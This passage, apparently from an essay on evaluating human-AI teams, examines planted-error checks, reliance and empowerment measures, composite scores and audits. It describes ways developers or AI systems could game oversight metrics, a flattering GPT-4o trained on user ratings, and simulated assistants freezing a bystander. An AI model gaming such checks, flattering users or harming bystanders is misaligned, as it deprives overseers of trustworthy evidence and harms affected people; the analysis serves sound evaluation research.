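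A developer could still exploit the rule by making a model fail alone on tasks it handles badly in teams. Suppose a model solves 200 tasks alone and 150 of them with the difficult teammate, for a score of 75%. If the developer made it fail 30 of the other 50 alone, those tasks would no longer count and its score would rise to 88%. Keeping 80 tasks private makes this harder, and publishing how many tasks each model solves alone could expose it. But a low count doesn't prove cheating. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's flagship models, solved 186 tasks alone, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 231.

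## Rewarding checking, skill and control directly

An evaluator can measure what the team score leaves out instead of adjusting the score. She can test people's unaided skill, whether they notice errors, whether they rely on the AI in the right cases and whether they can still change the outcome. But developers and workers can raise the results on most of these tests without making the person any more useful.

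### Planted errors

Paying people for correct results becomes a more expensive way to get them to check the AI's work as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues propose using sentinel tasks instead. The employer deliberately makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share ρ of tasks. The worker knows the share but not which tasks are sentinels, and she earns a bonus b for each sentinel she gets right.

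In the simple model from earlier, a worker who catches a share e of errors bears an effort cost of e²/2 per task. Her expected bonus is ρbe, so a risk-neutral worker does best by choosing

e = ρb

This formula does not include the AI's error rate, so if 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 4, she catches 20% of errors however good the AI is. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.04 per task. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, getting the same effort by paying for each correct result would cost about 9.84 per task. The 0.04 excludes base pay and the cost of preparing the sentinels, but the difference is still very large.

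Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data as part of a method that also chooses which items to send to people. The method cut the cost of reaching a given precision by 70% to 80%. The simulated workers followed the model, so the result does not show how real people would respond. In a further test, the method still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers made only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the employer expected.

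The scheme depends on workers not recognizing the sentinels. An employer can create sentinels by altering the AI's answers, which is easy but may produce errors that look unnatural. She can also reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited.

Partial recognition of sentinels weakens the incentive to check but doesn't remove it. The incentive depends on how likely a worker thinks it is that a task that looks ordinary is a sentinel. If she puts this at 4% instead of 5%, she catches 16% of errors instead of 20%. If she can spot every sentinel before she starts checking, she has no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues add that recognition does little harm in work like proofreading, where a worker has to read the text carefully before she can recognize a planted mistake.

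When a task has only two possible answers, a worker can get every sentinel right without checking anything by reversing every answer the AI gives. She earns 0.20 per task and makes all of the AI's right answers wrong. This can't happen in the model, because workers are assumed to change only wrong answers. A real employer would also need to plant some answers already verified as right and withhold bonuses from anyone who changes them.

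Catching planted errors is also different from contributing. The following figures are for 10,000 ordinary tasks and the 526 sentinels that go with them, with the same bonus of 4:

| AI error rate | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Cost of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 105 | 40 | 421 |
| 0.002 | 105 | 4 | 421 |
| 0.0002 | 105 | 0.4 | 421 |

The worker looks equally vigilant in each row, but her marginal contribution falls in proportion to the AI's error rate. If correcting a real error is worth 50 to the employer, the 40 corrections in the first row are worth 2,000, which easily justifies the bonuses, while the 4 in the second row are worth only 200. Checking is not worthwhile when the AI makes almost no errors, even if sentinels make it affordable.

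The catch rate in a sentinel test may also exaggerate how alert people are in ordinary work. If an AI errs 2% of the time, adding sentinels raises the share of wrong answers to about 7%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. This is an advantage if the employer uses sentinels all the time, but it misleads an evaluator who uses them only in the test.

A developer could also exploit the test if a benchmark ranked AI systems by how many planted errors their users caught. The developer could train its system to warn users about any answer the system would not have given. Users would then catch nearly all the planted errors but no more of the system's own mistakes.

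### Bonuses that vary with the case

An employer can also pay people a bonus for solving tasks themselves where their judgment is most useful, and Holstein and colleagues work out how large it should be. If solving a task takes effort that a person values at 2 pence and she would be right 80% of the time, a bonus of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 pence for a correct solution offsets the effort on average. She then accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely as hers to be right.

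In their 2025 experiment with distorted images, the ordinary reward was 6 pence for each correct label. The other two groups earned 3 pence plus a bonus for solving the image themselves, either 3 pence on every image or 6 pence only where the AI's confidence was low. As described earlier, acceptance of the AI's labels fell sharply and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the results for different kinds of image varied more:

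| Images | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and people about equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus seems to have helped, as intended, on the images where people had the advantage. But people with this bonus reported a higher mental load and labelled fewer images in the five minutes, about 23.6 on average compared with 25.4 with ordinary pay. Multiplying by overall accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct labels per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with ordinary pay, so an employer who cared about output per hour would have preferred ordinary pay.

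Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but this seems doubtful. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would often arise by chance. The fall in acceptance was much larger and is convincing.

Some participants collected the bonus by copying the AI's answer. Sentinels, which are tasks where the AI's answer contains a planted error, prevent this because copying the error earns nothing. A targeted bonus also depends on the AI's stated confidence being low, so people would earn it on more tasks if a developer made the AI sound less sure.

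### Time, edits and overrides

Process measures describe how people work rather than what they produce. Software can easily record how long someone spends on a task, how much she edits and how often she overrides the AI. These records can reveal neglect, since nobody can check a 40-page contract in ten seconds. They are much weaker evidence of good work, because a person can spend longer than she needs to or reword sentences that were already fine.

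An override rate also ignores whether the overrides are right. Suppose two people each change 13 of an AI's 100 answers. One fixes 8 and spoils 5, which adds 3 points to the AI's score, while the other fixes 5 and spoils 8, which takes 3 points away. An employer who set a target for overrides would reward them equally, and anyone below the target could reach it by changing answers at random.

Developers can also classify whole conversations by whether the AI assists a person or does the task for her. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which labels 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. The labels help track how people use AI, and they cover far more work than any experiment could. But they don't show whether a person's involvement improved anything. The share can rise because different people start using the product or bring different tasks to it, and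 a developer could also raise it by making the assistant stop for approval at every trivial step.

Even a measure that combines process with results can favour replacing the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose a "discounted pass rate" as a better measure of coding assistants than how often programmers accept their suggestions. It gives a wrong program zero and a correct one

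0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The exponent counts the text the person reads and writes. If she writes 100 tokens of a correct 500-token program and reads 400 from the AI, the score is 0.914. If the AI writes all 500 and she only reads them, the score is 0.951. The measure sensibly penalizes an assistant that wastes her time, but it also gives her the best score when she writes none of the program herself.

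### Separating discernment from acceptance

Reliance measures assess whether people follow the AI in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her initial answer. It compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two answers.

Suppose the AI would score 0.80 alone and the person 0.70. They agree on 60 of 100 tasks and are both right on 55 of these. On the other 40, exactly one of them is right. Half of these 40 are familiar cases, in which the AI is right 90% of the time, and half are unusual ones, in which it is right 35% of the time. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the familiar cases and the person in the unusual ones, and scores 0.86.

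The person follows the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, 15 of each kind, and scores 0.775. Someone who also followed it 30 times but chose the cases as well as possible would score 0.83. The 5.5-point difference comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, which the framework calls discrimination loss. The other 3 points of her shortfall come from following it too often.

| User | Disagreements in which she follows the AI | Score | Loss from following too often | Discrimination loss |
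|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 75% | 0.775 | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0.800 | 6 points | 0 |
| Ideal | 50% | 0.860 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows that a developer could game discrimination loss by persuading the person to accept everything, which removes the loss because she no longer chooses which cases to accept. A developer rewarded only for reducing this loss would have the same incentive to persuade her as one rewarded for the team score, so an evaluator has to report both losses together.

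The framework can change what an experiment seems to show. Its researchers applied it to the law school questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. The researchers' main estimate of ideal performance is an upper bound, because almost every question was unique and the calculation could treat each correct answer as known. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

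A related measure, from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much a person could contribute. It calculates how much the best possible decisions would improve if the decision-maker knew the person's judgment as well as the AI's. Suppose an AI gives each patient in a group a 60% chance of having a disease, and a doctor suspects it in half of them. If 90% of the patients she suspects have the disease and 30% of the others do, her judgment raises the best achievable accuracy for this group from 60% to 80%.

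If the doctor always deferred to the AI, the team would do no better than the AI alone, so measuring the marginal human contribution would not reveal that she has information to add. The information measure shows that she does, and that the way they work together wastes it. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, people gained more from AI models that had more information to add to their own judgment.

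A measure of how informative a person's answers are can reward poor judgment. A doctor who was wrong about every patient would get the highest possible score, since an ideal decision-maker could reverse her answers. The measure also requires known outcomes and a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice.

### Rewarding an AI for giving people more control

Some researchers want to reward AI for increasing people's power to affect what happens. They use a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

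empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's choice of actions, S is the situation that results, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose. If she has four buttons, her empowerment is 2 bits when they lead to four different results and zero when they all lead to the same one.

A reviewer with working "approve" and "reject" buttons has 1 bit of empowerment, while one whose rejections nobody acts on has none. Empowerment can therefore distinguish real authority from authority on paper, but it does not show whether the reviewer uses that authority. Researchers often use "effective empowerment" instead, which is calculated from people's actual choices rather than the maximum over all possible ways of choosing. A reviewer who approves everything then scores zero, but one who rejects 2%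 of answers after careful checking scores only about 0.14 bits, and one who rejects half of them at random scores a full bit.

Empowerment also ignores how much a choice matters. Someone who can choose among 16 fonts has 4 bits of empowerment, while someone who decides whether a patient has surgery has 1. An evaluator must specify whose empowerment she is measuring. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the same quantity to AI agents to estimate how capable they are.

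Ellis and colleagues used the idea to train coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence on the final program, so the assistant should complete the predictable part and then stop. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, it would learn to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

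With a language model playing the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary training. The researchers then ran a study with 18 people, comparing a trained assistant with an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time:

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
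| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People seem to like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. But these results are about preferences and typing, and do not show that participants solved more problems or kept more skill. Participants also accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer of them, so each participant accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other assistant.

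The method also depends on what the language model can predict. Ellis and colleagues deliberately withheld the problem statement from the model that estimated the probabilities. A strong model that had seen the problem might be able to predict the whole solution, and the assistant would then learn to write all of it. As models improve, a rule that leaves people only the unpredictable parts may leave them less and less to write.

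### When empowering one person disempowers another

Increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's. For instance, an assistant that runs a manager's calendar might reserve the best meeting rooms and leave none for her colleagues. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simple simulation. A user and a bystander moved around a 5 × 5 grid towards their own goals while an assistant helped only the user, mainly by moving boxes out of the way.

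The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help her reach it. This table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts in each row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
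|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any loss of empowerment counts as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander randomly would therefore "disempower" her in about half the layouts, so most of these rates are not strong evidence of systematic harm, though the 96% rate is. Assistants that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander when she came near, probably because her movements got in the way. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because the empowerment calculation already assumed that she would move at random.

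Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, and nobody knows how much weight each person should get. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines power fairly across a population and over time. It relies on a model of how people behave, so a mistaken model could lead the AI to protect options that people don't want or can't use.

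A centaur evaluation with one participant cannot detect this kind of harm. An evaluator would also have to measure what happens to the work of people who share a calendar, a codebase or a budget with the user.

### Combining several metrics

Each metric has its own weakness, so an evaluator might combine several into one score to make it harder for a developer to succeed by exploiting a single weakness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest choosing and weighting metrics according to the kind of work. For writing code together in real time, they would emphasize smooth turn-taking. For supervising an AI's decisions, they would emphasize how many errors the human supervisors detect and whether those supervisors can stay attentive.

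A weighted sum lets a developer offset a loss in one measure with a gain in another. Suppose the score is the average of T and unaided skill. If T rises from 0.90 to 0.96 while skill falls from 0.70 to 0.66, the average rises from 0.80 to 0.81. An evaluator can prevent this trade by requiring a minimum level of skill, but a developer then gains nothing by exceeding it.

Composite scores also leave things out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that if putting more effort into one activity makes it harder for someone to put effort into another, a stronger reward for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the other.

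Suppose a developer divides effort between the team score (t) and protecting users' skill (s), at a cost of (t² + s² + ts)/2. The last term represents competition for the same engineers. Nobody measures skill, but the developer cares about its reputation and values each unit of s at 1. The best choices are:

| Reward per unit of t | Effort on the team score | Effort on users' skill |
|---|---|---|
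| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

Doubling the reward for the team score triples the effort on it and ends all effort to protect skill. The developer values skill as much as before, but it now profits more from having its engineers work on the team score. If the two activities didn't compete for resources, the stronger reward wouldn't reduce the effort to protect skill.

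Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when an important activity is hard to measure, it can be better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only what is easy to measure. Adding a small weight for skill to a composite score may therefore not be enough. The designer might also have to weaken the reward for the team score, for example by reporting broad grades instead of an exact ranking. This would disappoint advocates who want team scores to strongly influence AI development.

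Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure activities to different people. A company could have a separate group protect users' skill and pay that group regardless of the team score. The group would still need enough authority to delay a release.

### Auditing or training

Evaluators can learn more from these metrics if developers do not train on them. When a developer trains an AI to increase the number of planted errors that users catch, a high catch rate no longer shows whether users would notice the AI's own mistakes. OpenAI lacked an independent check when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it had trained the model partly on user ratings and then relied on user reactions to approve it.

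Auditing also needs far fewer people than training on the same measure, which would require vastly more sessions. An evaluator can estimate a catch rate of 20% to within about 10 points with about 60 planted errors.

The case against training is weaker for rewards that do not depend on how a person reacts. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a document, such as a radiology report, and point out findings that another AI's recommendation had missed. The reward was higher when these findings would have improved the best possible decision, judged by the true outcome, and zero for findings that the document did not contain. The resulting system improved human decisions in a content moderation study.

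This model cannot increase its reward by sounding convincing, because the reward is the same whether or not anyone believes it. The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained on existing programs has the same advantage. Both are counterexamples to a rule against all training on such measures. But *ComplLLM* rewards the AI for what it adds to a decision, which gives the developer no reason to preserve the person's part in that decision. A system that finds all the relevant evidence may eventually not need a person to weigh it.

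Time spent, overrides, planted errors caught and feelings of control all depend on behaviour the AI can influence, so they are better suited to audits than to rewards. An audit still puts some pressure on the metric if it decides which systems a company may release. Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to respond to team benchmarks partly by changing the software around a model or the data behind it, which can exploit a metric's weaknesses just as training can.

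Repeated attempts make it easier to pass an audit by luck. If a system with a serious flaw has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten slightly different versions has about an 89% chance that at least one will pass. An auditor can limit the number of attempts, use new planted errors each time and tell the developer only whether the system passed. Withholding the details makes the audit harder to game, but it also makes it harder for an honest developer to find and fix the flaw.
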